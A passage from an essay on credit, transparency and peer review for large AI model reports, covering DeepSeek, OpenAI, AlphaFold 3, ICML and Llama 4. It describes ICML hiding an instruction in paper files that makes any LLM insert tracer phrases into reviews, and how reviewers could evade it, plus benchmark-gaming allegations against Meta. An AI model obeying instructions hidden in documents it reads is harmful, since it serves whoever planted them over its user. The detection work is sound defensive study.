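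Yang, Ginther and Wu (2025), in *Large Teams Overshadow Individual Recognition*, compared these shares with an estimate of the credit that other scientists give each author. The estimate comes from an algorithm by Shen and Barabási, based on which other papers people cite alongside a paper. Suppose a student and a professor write a paper together, and everyone who cites it also cites an older paper that the professor wrote alone. Each gets half a unit of credit for the joint paper, and the professor gets a whole unit for the older one. The student then has 0.5 of the 2 units, so the student's share drops from 50% to 25%.

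Yang and colleagues could match measures of work and credit for 181,289 papers. In teams of two, the first author did 0.2% more of the work than the last author and got 8% less credit. In teams of six, the first author did 42% more work and got 13% less credit. Career length predicted who would get the most credit better than doing the most work did. The study found a similar gap in Nobel Prizes. The prize-winning papers averaged 1.5 authors in the early 1900s and 4.5 by 2016, but the number of winners per paper stayed at about 1.1.

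The credit half of this result is partly built into the method. An algorithm that rewards a long record in the field will favour people with long careers, whatever they did on a particular paper. The algorithm doesn't survey readers, but Shen and Barabási showed that it picks out the prizewinner in 81% of Nobel-winning papers with several authors, so it seems to track reputation fairly well. But the senior author may also have had the idea, which macros can't show.

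The measure of work has larger problems, the main one being that it captures writing, and mostly the writing of equations. An engineer who kept a training run going for three months but never worked on the draft would score zero. The earlier study that matched authors with their GitHub accounts comes closer to measuring engineering, but it covers only code that people shared.

The method is also better at detecting whether someone wrote than at measuring how much. In *Writing Patterns Reveal a Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, Yang, Pei and Wu (2025) checked it against 1,276 contribution statements from four journals. The statements credited 88% of the people it identified as writers with writing, and it identified 69% of all the people credited with writing. To check its estimates of how much each person wrote, they had editing histories for only two papers, with 14 author records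 in total. The correlation was moderate (0.50) and could plausibly be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

Pei and colleagues point out that the method may also underestimate the contributions of people publishing their first papers, who have no earlier macros to match. Since these people are often first authors, the real gap in work could be wider than 42%. But first authors mostly write the methods and results, while last authors put more of their effort into the introduction and discussion, so the two shares measure different kinds of work.

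The comparison with credit covers teams of two to seven people, and the first author's disadvantage grew with team size. That trend should not be extended to a report with thousands of names, where first place may mean nothing.

### What analysts read into DeepSeek's lists

Outsiders use long author lists anyway because they have little else. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford University, wanted to know where the people behind DeepSeek's models had trained. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), they combined the author lists of five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and early 2025, which gave them 223 names. They found profiles for 211 of these in OpenAlex, a free database of research. The profiles listed each person's publications, citations and past institutions.

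Of the 201 people whose institutions were known, 111 had only ever worked or studied in China, and 49 had spent some time at a US institution. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train leading AI researchers on its own. Their *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) uses the findings to urge US policymakers to reinvest in attracting and keeping talent.

The main weakness is how the study matches names. It lists the drug company Pfizer, a cancer centre in Texas and a fuel-cell maker among the US institutions of DeepSeek's authors. It gives several authors a current post in the United States, including one at a children's hospital in Boston. It also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States. Some of these records probably belong to other people with the same names. Many different Chinese names look identical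 in the Latin alphabet, and DeepSeek lists some of its authors with initials only.

If the database mixed authors' records with those of namesakes abroad, the share of people who never left China could be even higher than the study found, which would strengthen its main conclusion. But such errors would weaken a second conclusion, that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had assumed. The average of 61 publications per author could reflect an experienced team, or the database could have merged several people into one.

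Zegart and Johnston also compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people on OpenAI's list for its o1 model. They described many of DeepSeek's central contributors as better published and more consistently cited. The median DeepSeek author had more publications (24 against 16) but fewer citations (249 against 338).

The study calls everyone on the lists a researcher, but the V3 report puts 30 of its 197 authors under data annotation and 17 under business and compliance. The publication records of almost a quarter of these people therefore have little to do with the quality of DeepSeek's research.

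The Hoover Institution updated the study in June 2026, adding DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 reports. The number of authors rose to 356, and 53.5% of those with known institutions had only Chinese ones. The median number of citations rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers had cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers so quickly, according to the update. Under full counting, each citation of a DeepSeek report counts in full for everyone on its author list, including the annotators. Being listed therefore raised people's citation counts, which analysts then used to judge how accomplished DeepSeek's staff were.

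The lists were more useful for finding the people at the centre. Only 31 names appeared on all five papers. Four of these people, including Daya Guo, were core contributors both to a DeepSeek model for programming and to R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous. ByteDance hired Guo in April 2026, according to *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026), a Bloomberg item that relays a Chinese news report. His pay could average 100 million yuan (14.7 million dollars) a year, depending on the value of his stock options. Anyone who had compared the author lists a year earlier would have noticed him, because the lists separated core contributors from other contributors, though this doesn't prove that ByteDance found him that way. DeepSeek's later reports group people only by type of work, which would not have distinguished him from more than a hundred colleagues.

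### How recruiters find people

Competition for such people became intense in 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out to hire about 50 researchers for a new laboratory. Dow Jones' *Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025) reports that he read research papers himself to find candidates and discussed hundreds of them in a group chat with two executives. Recruiters could also check a candidate's citation count on Google Scholar. One of the people Zuckerberg contacted, Yu Zhang, had hardly any online presence apart from his papers.

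Citation counts work well for a paper with a few authors, but on a report with hundreds, the person who designed the model gets the same count as the person who arranged its launch. This makes labels in a contributor list valuable. When Meta hired Trapit Bansal from OpenAI, VCPost's *OpenAI 'Recalibrating' Employee Compensations to Combat Meta's Staff 'Poaching' Spree* (2025) introduced him as one of the "foundational contributors" to o1. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) called another recruit, Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT and GPT-4. About 280 people on OpenAI's GPT-4 list could call themselves co-creators in some sense, so such a phrase means little unless someone vouches for it.

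A place on a small author list still matters years later. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) covered the moves of Noam Shazeer and Ashish Vaswani, two of the eight people who introduced the Transformer in 2017. But it also noted that the most wanted researchers offer what papers and code don't contain, because they know which ideas are worth pursuing, have run enormous experiments and can persuade other good people to join them.

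A place on a list can also lose its value. After Meta released Llama 4 to a cool reception in April 2025, some of its researchers removed the model from their LinkedIn profiles, according to Dow Jones. Their credit would have stayed the same under any of the three formulas.

### Why companies hold back papers and names

Companies have limited what their researchers can publish, and there is some evidence of why. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month delay for some papers on generative AI. Fortune (2026) later summarised the aim as stopping competitors from benefiting from the research. The Financial Times relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so this is the motive as insiders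 understood it.

It is less certain whether the rules drove people away. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports one anonymous researcher's view that being unable to publish ruins a research career, and adds that some people left DeepMind for this reason. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI systems, left for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that Google had been by far the best place to do open research when he joined in 2018, but that a lot had changed since.

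The data firm Zeki found that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Fortune reported that Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But the figures don't show why people left, and rivals were also offering them a great deal of money.

The reasons for hiding names are mostly guesswork. ByteDance may use aliases to keep recruiters away. Osawa, Liu and Yang reported in *Tencent Poaches ByteDance Researchers as China AI Race Heats Up* that Tencent was hiring ByteDance's staff. Security is another possible reason. Dow Jones reported that Anthropic's leaders were worried enough about foreign spies to invite an FBI agent to brief employees.

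An alias probably gives little protection against a determined rival. The researchers on Zuckerberg's list mostly knew one another and compared offers. A contract can prevent poaching more directly. According to Fortune (2025), Google DeepMind bars some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months after they leave, while continuing to pay them.

### What replaces the byline

Inside a company, managers can tell who did what from performance reviews, records of who changed which code, and their own memory of the project. These sources are better than any byline, and they cover the engineer who repairs machines at night as well as the researcher who writes the paper. But they belong to the company, so an employee who leaves usually can't take them along, and a new employer has to rely on what former colleagues are willing to say.

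Particle physicists have the same difficulty with internal notes and letters of reference. But outsiders can look up their elected posts and conference talks, and their collaborations don't compete with the universities that want to hire their members. A researcher at a frontier lab, by contrast, may need a reference from a manager who is trying to keep her from leaving.

Money has become the clearest form of recognition. Fortune reported that some of OpenAI's top researchers could earn more than $10 million a year by mid-2025. Entrepreneur's *'I'll Fight to Keep Every One of You'* reported that after Meta hired several OpenAI employees that summer, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, told staff the company was "recalibrating" pay and looking for "creative ways to recognize and reward top talent". Chen also promised not to treat other staff unfairly in order to keep anyone.

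A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that money was the main reason several people left the start-up Thinking Machines in January 2026. But Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) found that top researchers kept changing labs even after offers of enormous pay, prestigious titles and vast computing resources.

Pay is also a poor public record. Companies rarely publish individual salaries, and the figures that reach the press are often disputed. Meta called one report of an offer worth up to $1.5 billion "inaccurate and ridiculous". A salary reflects how much a company wanted to hire or keep someone, which depends as much on their other offers as on their work.

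### Who loses

This system suits people like Shazeer and Vaswani, who were already well known when the lists grew long. Someone who joins a frontier lab straight from university may spend her most productive years on reports that list her as one name among many. If her manager leaves or forgets her, hardly anyone outside the lab can confirm what she did. The LaTeX studies suggest that junior people get too little credit even in teams of six, where outsiders could still find out who did what with some effort.

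Moving to a university is harder still, and most of the movement is from universities to industry. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Schneier on Security, 2026) cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations.

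Researchers who want to return to academia face hiring committees that look for first-author papers. Suppose a researcher spends three years at a lab and appears on three reports with author lists as long as that of Gemini 2.5. Full counting would give her three publications, perhaps with thousands of citations, while fractional counting would give her less than a thousandth of one paper. A committee could defend either figure, but couldn't judge from either whether she can lead a research project. If the lab has also held back her own papers, she has little else to show. Universities can ask for talks, code and detailed references instead, but reviewing them takes more work than counting papers, and what she can share depends on what her old employer allows her to discuss.

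Contractors and data workers lose the most, because they often have neither the byline nor its replacements. DeepSeek's first paper, from January 2024, listed 86 authors and separately named 53 other contributors, 36 of them annotators. Zegart and Johnston found that 40 of the 53 were later listed as authors on at least one DeepSeek paper. Some of them may have been doing the same job while the company changed its mind about whether that job merited authorship.

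Even so, DeepSeek's lists probably name only a small part of the workforce behind its data. In *The Human Cost of DeepSeek*, Casilli, Le Bonniec and Posada (2025) argue that the company's success depended on data work that the Chinese government subsidises. Tax breaks and other incentives have helped create large annotation centres in smaller cities. DeepSeek named about 30 annotators in its V3 report, far fewer than such centres employ.

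People who label a lab's data through an outside firm don't get the lab's performance reviews or stock options. Their supervisor may never have met the researchers who use their work. When they apply for another job, they may not be able to name the model they helped train.

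## Since 2023: can outsiders check and review the work?

Readers cannot tell from a contributor list, even a perfect one, whether a report's results are right. In particle physics, a collaboration's own reviewers check a result before it goes to a journal, and in genomics other researchers can work with the released data. Outsiders checking a report on a leading AI model depend on what the company chooses to share.

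### Three ways to check a model

Researchers use the word "reproducible" for three kinds of check, which require different things from the company:

- **Rerunning the code.** With an ordinary paper, this means running the authors' program on their data to see whether it gives the same numbers. With a language model, it means running the finished model. An outsider needs the code, suitable chips and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers it learned in training. This shows whether the model behaves as described, but not how the company made it.
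- **Repeating the training.** An outsider needs the training data or exact instructions for collecting it, the training code, the settings and a great deal of computing power. This tests whether the published method really produces such a model. Training involves chance, so a second run would give a similar model and not an identical one.
- **Repeating only the evaluation.** An outsider needs access to the model, the test questions, the exact prompts and the program that scores the answers. A paid online service can be enough for access, so this is usually the cheapest check. The prompts matter because small changes in wording can change a score. But even a score that outsiders can repeat means little if the model saw the questions during training.

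### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* named about 280 people but ruled out the first two checks. OpenAI withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how it built the dataset. It cited competition and safety, without explaining which reason applied to which detail. It planned to share more with selected third parties, who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

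Outsiders could still repeat some of the evaluation, because OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 and released Evals, its software for testing models. But they could not search the training data for the test questions, so they had to trust OpenAI's own search. OpenAI's precautions were sensible. It left BIG-bench, the collection of tests by about 450 authors, out of its results after finding that parts of it had accidentally entered the training data. For each exam, it also ran a version without the questions found in the training data, and reported the lower of the two scores.

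The same problem affects the main scientific result in *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would learn from much smaller models, some trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing. It fitted the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*,

where *C* is the amount of computing, *L* is the model's error in predicting text, and *c* is the error that would remain however much computing one added. The prediction was very accurate. But the graph gives computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's own total, so nobody else can compare the curve with their own models. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after training began, and readers have only its word for that too.

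### The transparency index

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies on how much they disclose. For the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies by asking 100 questions about each company's main model and giving one point for each sufficient disclosure. Thirty-four questions cover what went into the model, such as data and computing, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its use after release.

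Seven companies wrote reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies could then correct or add to their disclosures, which raised the average score by almost ten points. The scores therefore depend partly on how much effort a company puts into the index, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

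The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Meta's score fell 29 points in a year, and OpenAI's fell 14.

Changes to the index made the fall look worse than it was. The researchers made many questions stricter, and 55 of the 100 were new. They also scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26). Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so a good part of the drop comes from the choice of companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of companies that agreed to submit a report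 fell from 74% to 30%.

The answers most relevant to checking a model are worse than the averages suggest:

| What an outsider would need | Companies that provided it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | 5 |
| Code to train and run the model | 1 (IBM) |
| The size of the training data | 5 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the tests of ability | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Code and prompts to repeat the tests of risk | 1 (IBM) |
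| Code and prompts to repeat the tests of safety measures | 0 |
| The overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' abilities, but almost all of them reported scores that outsiders could not properly reproduce.

Listing many authors did not mean that a company was open about its model. Google listed 3,295 names for Gemini 2.5 but got no points on the index for information about the model itself, such as its size and design. Anthropic, whose system cards name no authors, met three of the five standards on risks, while Google and Meta each met one. The index also covers how a company organises the staff who build and release its model, information that would help readers of a long author list more than additional names would. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed this.

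Wan and colleagues suggest that AI companies keep details of their data and computing secret because copyright holders are suing several of them over training data, and because they may see their computing resources as an advantage over rivals. But IBM met all 34 standards for disclosing what went into its model, including its estimated cost of 10 million dollars. Secrecy is therefore a choice, although the details of IBM's small model were probably less useful to competitors than those of GPT-4 would have been.

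There is little sign of improvement in 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable "open" releases came with the full description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the training even for most models that anyone can download. A public consortium in Switzerland has released a national model's weights, data and training code, which shows that more openness is possible.

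### AlphaFold 3: published without code

A scientific journal can refuse a paper if its authors won't share what reviewers need, but *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024 without the code. AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the shapes that proteins form together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. The companies provided pseudocode (a step-by-step description of the program that a computer cannot run) and a free website for non-commercial use.

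In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to *Nature*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues objected that the website allowed only ten predictions a day, so testing the model on 1,000 structures would have taken 100 days. The website also could not handle new drug-like molecules, although this ability was one of the paper's central claims. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. One of the ten scientists, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it.

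*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said that the journal accepts some papers without open code after weighing factors like biosecurity, and that the authors then provide an alternative such as pseudocode. This is a reasonable argument against giving the code to everyone, but a poor one against showing it to a reviewer in confidence.

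After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. The number of signatures later passed 1,000, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*. Isomorphic Labs dates the release of the code and weights to 11 November 2024, and *Nature* printed a notice about it two weeks later. The timing suggests that public pressure led to the release after a reviewer's requests had failed.

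The release only partly solved the problem. The notice, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), calls the code "inference code", meaning that it runs the trained model but does not train a new one. Academics could now do the first of the three checks, but companies could not. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* describes the licence as strict.

### Does team size cause the secrecy?

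A long author list doesn't force a team to keep its work secret. AlphaFold 3 had 48 authors, far fewer than the reports on leading language models, yet its developers withheld the code. Much larger teams have been more open. The Human Genome Project posted new sequences online every day, and Meta released the weights of Llama 3, which lists 533 contributors.

Commercial interest explains more. DeepMind had released the code for AlphaFold 2, and researchers had built many tools on it. AlphaFold 3 was more useful for designing drugs, and Isomorphic Labs planned to use it for that. The developers had trained AlphaFold 3 partly on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures that would cost an estimated 20 billion dollars to replace. *The physics-AI dialogue in drug design* objects that companies can profit from publicly funded data without having to share in return.

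Commercial interest can also produce large teams. A company that expects to earn a lot from a model can afford hundreds of engineers and has more reason to hide their methods from rivals. Wan and colleagues found that developers disclosed the least about computing for the models that outsiders think used the most. That fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

But companies don't always profit from secrecy. The index's three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, whose lawyers and engineers probably want to know what they are buying. Whether a company shares its methods seems to depend more on its customers and how close its rivals are than on how many people it employs.

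The size of a project still limits the second check, because few outsiders could have afforded to train GPT-4 again even if OpenAI had published everything about it. But full disclosure would have let them look for mistakes in the data and code.

### DeepSeek-R1 goes through peer review

DeepSeek took the unusual step of submitting a paper on a famous model, R1, to a journal after releasing the model. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. The company released it in January 2025 and sent the manuscript to *Nature* on 14 February, according to *DeepSeek sets example for AI firms to have work peer reviewed* (2025). Eight reviewers commented over several rounds, and *Nature* published the paper on 17 September.

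A journal published Google's PaLM after peer review in 2023, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* later called R1 probably the first major language model to go through peer review. R1 was still a rare case, because it was already widely used and *Nature* published the exchanges with the reviewers alongside the paper.

In response to the review, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, explained more technical details, including the kinds of data it had used, and added information about safety. The paper's supplement also gave the cost of training R1 for the first time. It was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for V3 Base, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.

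The most important question was whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on answers from OpenAI's models, as some suspected. This mattered because of how R1 learned. DeepSeek had the model try each of a set of mathematics and programming problems several times. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, and training made the rewarded attempts more likely. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the reviewers, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that if the model makes 15 guesses and all of them are wrong, it learns nothing.

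The method therefore works only if the starting model is already fairly good. If each guess is right with probability *p*, the chance of at least one correct answer in 15 independent guesses is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>15</sup>.

For *p* = 5% this is 54%, but for *p* = 0.1% it is 1.5%. If V3 Base had learned from OpenAI's answers, part of R1's success would be due to OpenAI's models rather than DeepSeek's method.

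DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3 Base had learned from web pages, some of which could contain text written by other companies' models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found this answer as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Another reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but he pointed out that other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method and that their results suggested it worked well enough without OpenAI's examples. Those results are better evidence than DeepSeek's assurance, and the laboratories could obtain them because DeepSeek had described its method and released the weights.

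Even after peer review, DeepSeek did not publish its training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, criticizes the paper for giving the amount of data but not its source or how DeepSeek collected it. It also notes that the safety tests used fixed questions, while real attackers change their methods.

Kambhampati, who praised DeepSeek's openness, still thinks people read too much into the model's written reasoning. The training rewarded every step before a correct answer, including detours and dead ends, so it gives no reason to think the written steps describe how the model found the answer. He also warned that R1 might have memorised some of the test problems from the internet. The eight reviewers could get DeepSeek to explain its work more clearly, but they couldn't rule out memorisation without the training data.

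### Anonymity and conflicts of interest at conferences

The main machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Their review systems assume that a paper has a few authors, that reviewers don't know who wrote it, and that plenty of experts have no connection to the authors.

Anonymity fails when a paper is about a well-known model. Even if a team deletes its names from a paper on the next Gemini model, reviewers will know that Google wrote it. Changing the model's name wouldn't help much, since only a few companies can train on tens of thousands of chips. Reviewers may then be kinder to a famous laboratory, or harder on it. A small university team can stay anonymous more easily, so its papers and those from famous laboratories aren't reviewed on equal terms.

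Long author lists also strain the rules on conflicts of interest, which stop recent co-authors from reviewing each other's papers. A paper with *n* authors creates *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of people who may not review each other. The eight authors of the Transformer paper formed 28 pairs. The 3,295 people in the Gemini 2.5 report form

3,295 × 3,294 / 2 = 5,426,865 pairs.

Most of these pairs make little difference while both people work at Google, since colleagues at the same company should not review each other's work anyway. But if an engineer moves from Google to a university, a strict reading of the rule bars her from reviewing papers by 3,294 people, most of whom she has never met. She could be one of the few independent experts on how to train such models. Across several companies and reports, the rule could exclude many of the best-qualified reviewers.

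Leaving names out can instead hide real conflicts of interest. A conference's software can detect a conflict only if it has a record of two people working together. An unsigned Claude system card provides no such record, and the software cannot match the internal aliases in ByteDance's reports to people. Two people who worked closely on a model for a year could therefore review each other's papers after one of them changed jobs. A conference would do better to ask authors whom they have actually worked with, although it would have to rely on honest answers.

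### Reciprocal reviewing: one author's lapse, everyone's paper

Conferences also need enough reviewers. The 497 papers that ICML rejected in March 2026 for a breach of its reviewing rules were about 2% of submissions, so it received roughly 25,000 in total. To get enough reviewers, ICML requires each submission to include the name of a qualified author who will review. Anyone who submits four or more papers must also review or help to run the conference, although ICML allows exemptions.

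This rule places very little burden on large teams because it requires one reviewer per paper, however many authors the paper has. A team of 3,000 must supply the same single reviewer as a team of two, though it could easily spare more.

The penalties, by contrast, can affect every coauthor. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to "desk reject" every paper by an author who neglects their reviewing, which means turning the papers down without completing their review, however good they are. Neglect includes missing deadlines without notice, writing poor reviews and breaking the rules on AI use.

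If ICML applied this rule fully, a long author list would raise a paper's risk of rejection. Suppose each author who reviews has a 1% chance of a serious lapse, independently of the others. A paper with one reviewing author then has a 1% chance of being rejected for this reason, and a paper with 50 has a chance of 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or almost 40%. Teams would have a reason to leave minor contributors off the paper or to keep them from reviewing.

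In March 2026, ICML enforced a narrower version. It had offered reviewers two policies on large language models (LLMs). Policy A banned them completely, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing the reviewer's own text. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. Even so, 506 reviewers under Policy A used an LLM in 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026).

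The organisers caught them by hiding an instruction in each paper's file that told any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being picked. People then checked every suspicious review by hand. The organisers put the chance of having wrongly accused even one reviewer at 1 in 10,000. The method was much better at avoiding false accusations than at finding everyone who broke the rule, because a reviewer could defeat it by rewriting the LLM's text or removing the instruction.

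Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were the nominated reviewers for papers still under consideration, and ICML rejected all 497 of those papers. The other 108 were not nominated for any such paper, so no papers were rejected because of them. ICML did not reject a paper just because one of the 506 had co-written it. One area chair, an organiser who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, found that one paper in their group had been rejected under the policy, which they described on a personal blog (leimao, in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*).

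The nominated reviewers had agreed to the ban, but their co-authors may not have known what the reviewers were doing. A doctoral student could lose her only paper of the year because a colleague pasted someone else's manuscript into a chatbot. In defence of the rule, conferences have few other ways to punish bad reviewing, and a shared penalty encourages teams to nominate someone reliable. That works for five people who know each other, but on a report with thousands of names, most authors would have no say in who is nominated.

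For its 2026 conference, ICLR tied the penalties more closely to the people responsible for a text. Authors and reviewers had to disclose any use of an LLM and answer for what it produced. ICLR said it would reject papers that relied heavily on an LLM without disclosing it, a practice that often leads to false claims and invented references, and it planned penalties for reviewers who broke the rules. Rejection still penalizes every author, but at least for a fault in their own paper.

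### The case for publishing without review

AI companies can avoid all these difficulties by publishing reports themselves, and the best argument for doing so is speed. R1's review took seven months. By September, when *Nature* published the paper, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face alone. They needed to know about its abilities and risks when it was released in January. Delaying the report for review without also delaying the model would have left them worse off.

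Companies can also argue that publishing some details would help rivals or dangerous users, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article about AlphaFold 3 argued that companies should publish important advances with restrictions rather than keep them entirely secret. If journals and conferences demanded every detail, some companies would probably stop submitting papers.

Critics reply that companies want the prestige of science without its obligations. Wankowicz and colleagues thought DeepMind had disclosed enough for an announcement on its website but not for a journal paper. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* argues that the paper should have stayed a preprint or blog post until others could reproduce the results. Yates (2026), in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, accuses AI companies of using scientific publications to attract investors before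 selling shares to the public. He gives little evidence of their motives, but a technical report that appears on the day a product goes on sale also serves as publicity.

Showing confidential details to a few chosen outsiders, as OpenAI planned in 2023, is a possible compromise. But Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that companies increasingly share information in private, and that private sharing alone cannot create public trust. Tunstall made a similar point about R1, saying that outsiders will struggle to judge whether companies' models are dangerous unless the companies share much of their process publicly.

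A company can publish a report immediately and have it reviewed later, which weakens the argument that review is too slow. DeepSeek did this, releasing its report in January and a better, reviewed version in September. Other companies could do the same without delaying releases, but they would have to answer reviewers' questions about their data and methods, which many have so far preferred to keep private.

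## Who answers when a report is wrong

Outsiders rarely review technical reports and system cards before publication, so mistakes are usually found after people have begun to rely on these documents. Someone then has to explain the mistakes and correct them, but a report that lists 500 names, or none, doesn't show whose job that is.

### Four rules and one inflated score

Suppose a company publishes a report with 500 names on its new model. According to the report, the model scored 75% on a test of 1,000 questions. Months later, a user discovers that 200 of those questions, with their answers, were on web pages in the training data. The model got 190 of the 200 right, but only 560 of the other 800, which is 70%. Leaked questions raise a score by

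*f* × (*q* − *p*),

where *f* is the share of questions that leaked, *q* is the share of those that the model got right, and *p* is the share it would have got right without having seen them. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, *p* is 70%, and the leak added 0.2 × (95% − 70%), or 5 percentage points.

Very few of the 500 could have known that the training data contained test questions. Six people wrote the filter that should have removed them, but it searched for exact copies, and the web pages contained reworded versions. Four others ran the test, and a manager decided to print the score. These 11 could have caught the mistake, for example by trying the model on newly written questions. The other 489 had no reason to look at the training data, and many would not have had permission.

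Four different rules could decide who answers for the score:

1. **Every author answers for everything.** This is the strictest reading of what it means to sign a paper.
2. **Each author answers for a stated part.** The report needs a contribution statement detailed enough to show who did what.
3. **One named guarantor answers for the whole.** Drummond Rennie and colleagues proposed this for medical papers in 1997, and *The BMJ* asks for a guarantor.
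4. **Only the company answers.** Anthropic's unsigned system cards work this way.

| Rule | Who has a reason to check the score | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every author | All 500, though each can assume that someone else has done it | All 500, including the 489 who could not have found the leak |
| Stated part | The six who wrote the filter and the four who ran the test | Those ten, if anyone can decide whose part the leak belongs to |
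| Guarantor | The guarantor, who can order a check | The guarantor, even for other people's mistakes |
| Company alone | Whoever the company assigns | The company's reputation; managers may discipline staff privately |

The second rule is the fairest, but it can leave no one answerable for an error. The filter worked as designed and the testers ran the test correctly, so both groups can say they did their part. A guarantor would answer for how the parts fit together, much as OPERA's two leaders ended up doing for its false neutrino result. Combining the second and third rules is therefore probably best, provided the guarantor can see the data and hold back a doubtful score.

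A measure from Petersen and colleagues helps explain why the first rule suits small teams better. They define a team's transparency as *T* = *a*/*N*, where *a* is the number of members and *N* the number of working links between them. If everyone depends on everyone else, *T* equals 2/(*a* − 1), which is 1 for three people and 0.004 for 500. If the 500 are instead split into 50 groups of ten, with links only inside each group and among the 50 group leaders, the number of links drops from 124,750 to 3,475 and *T* rises to 0.14. But only the leaders can then see beyond their own group, so it makes little sense to hold the other 450 responsible for the whole report. The measure illustrates the problem but does not predict how often real teams make mistakes.

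### Llama 4: an anonymous charge and a named reply

Meta faced two complaints about test results when it released Llama 4 in April 2025. The first concerned LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for its Llama 4 Maverick model, which put it in second place. Meta disclosed in small print that the score came from an "experimental chat version", which people could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version 32nd.

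The second complaint was closer to the case of the leaked questions. In an anonymous post in Chinese, someone who claimed to have worked on Llama 4 alleged that managers had suggested mixing test questions into the later stages of training. The writer claimed to have resigned over this and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, replied publicly that the claim about training on test questions was "simply not true" and that Meta would never do it. He blamed the model's uneven quality on services that had not yet set it up properly.

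In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different versions of the model for different tests to get better results. His account supports the first complaint, but not the allegation about training on test questions. LeCun was neither a direct nor a neutral witness, since he had not led the work on Llama 4 and was by then starting a rival company.

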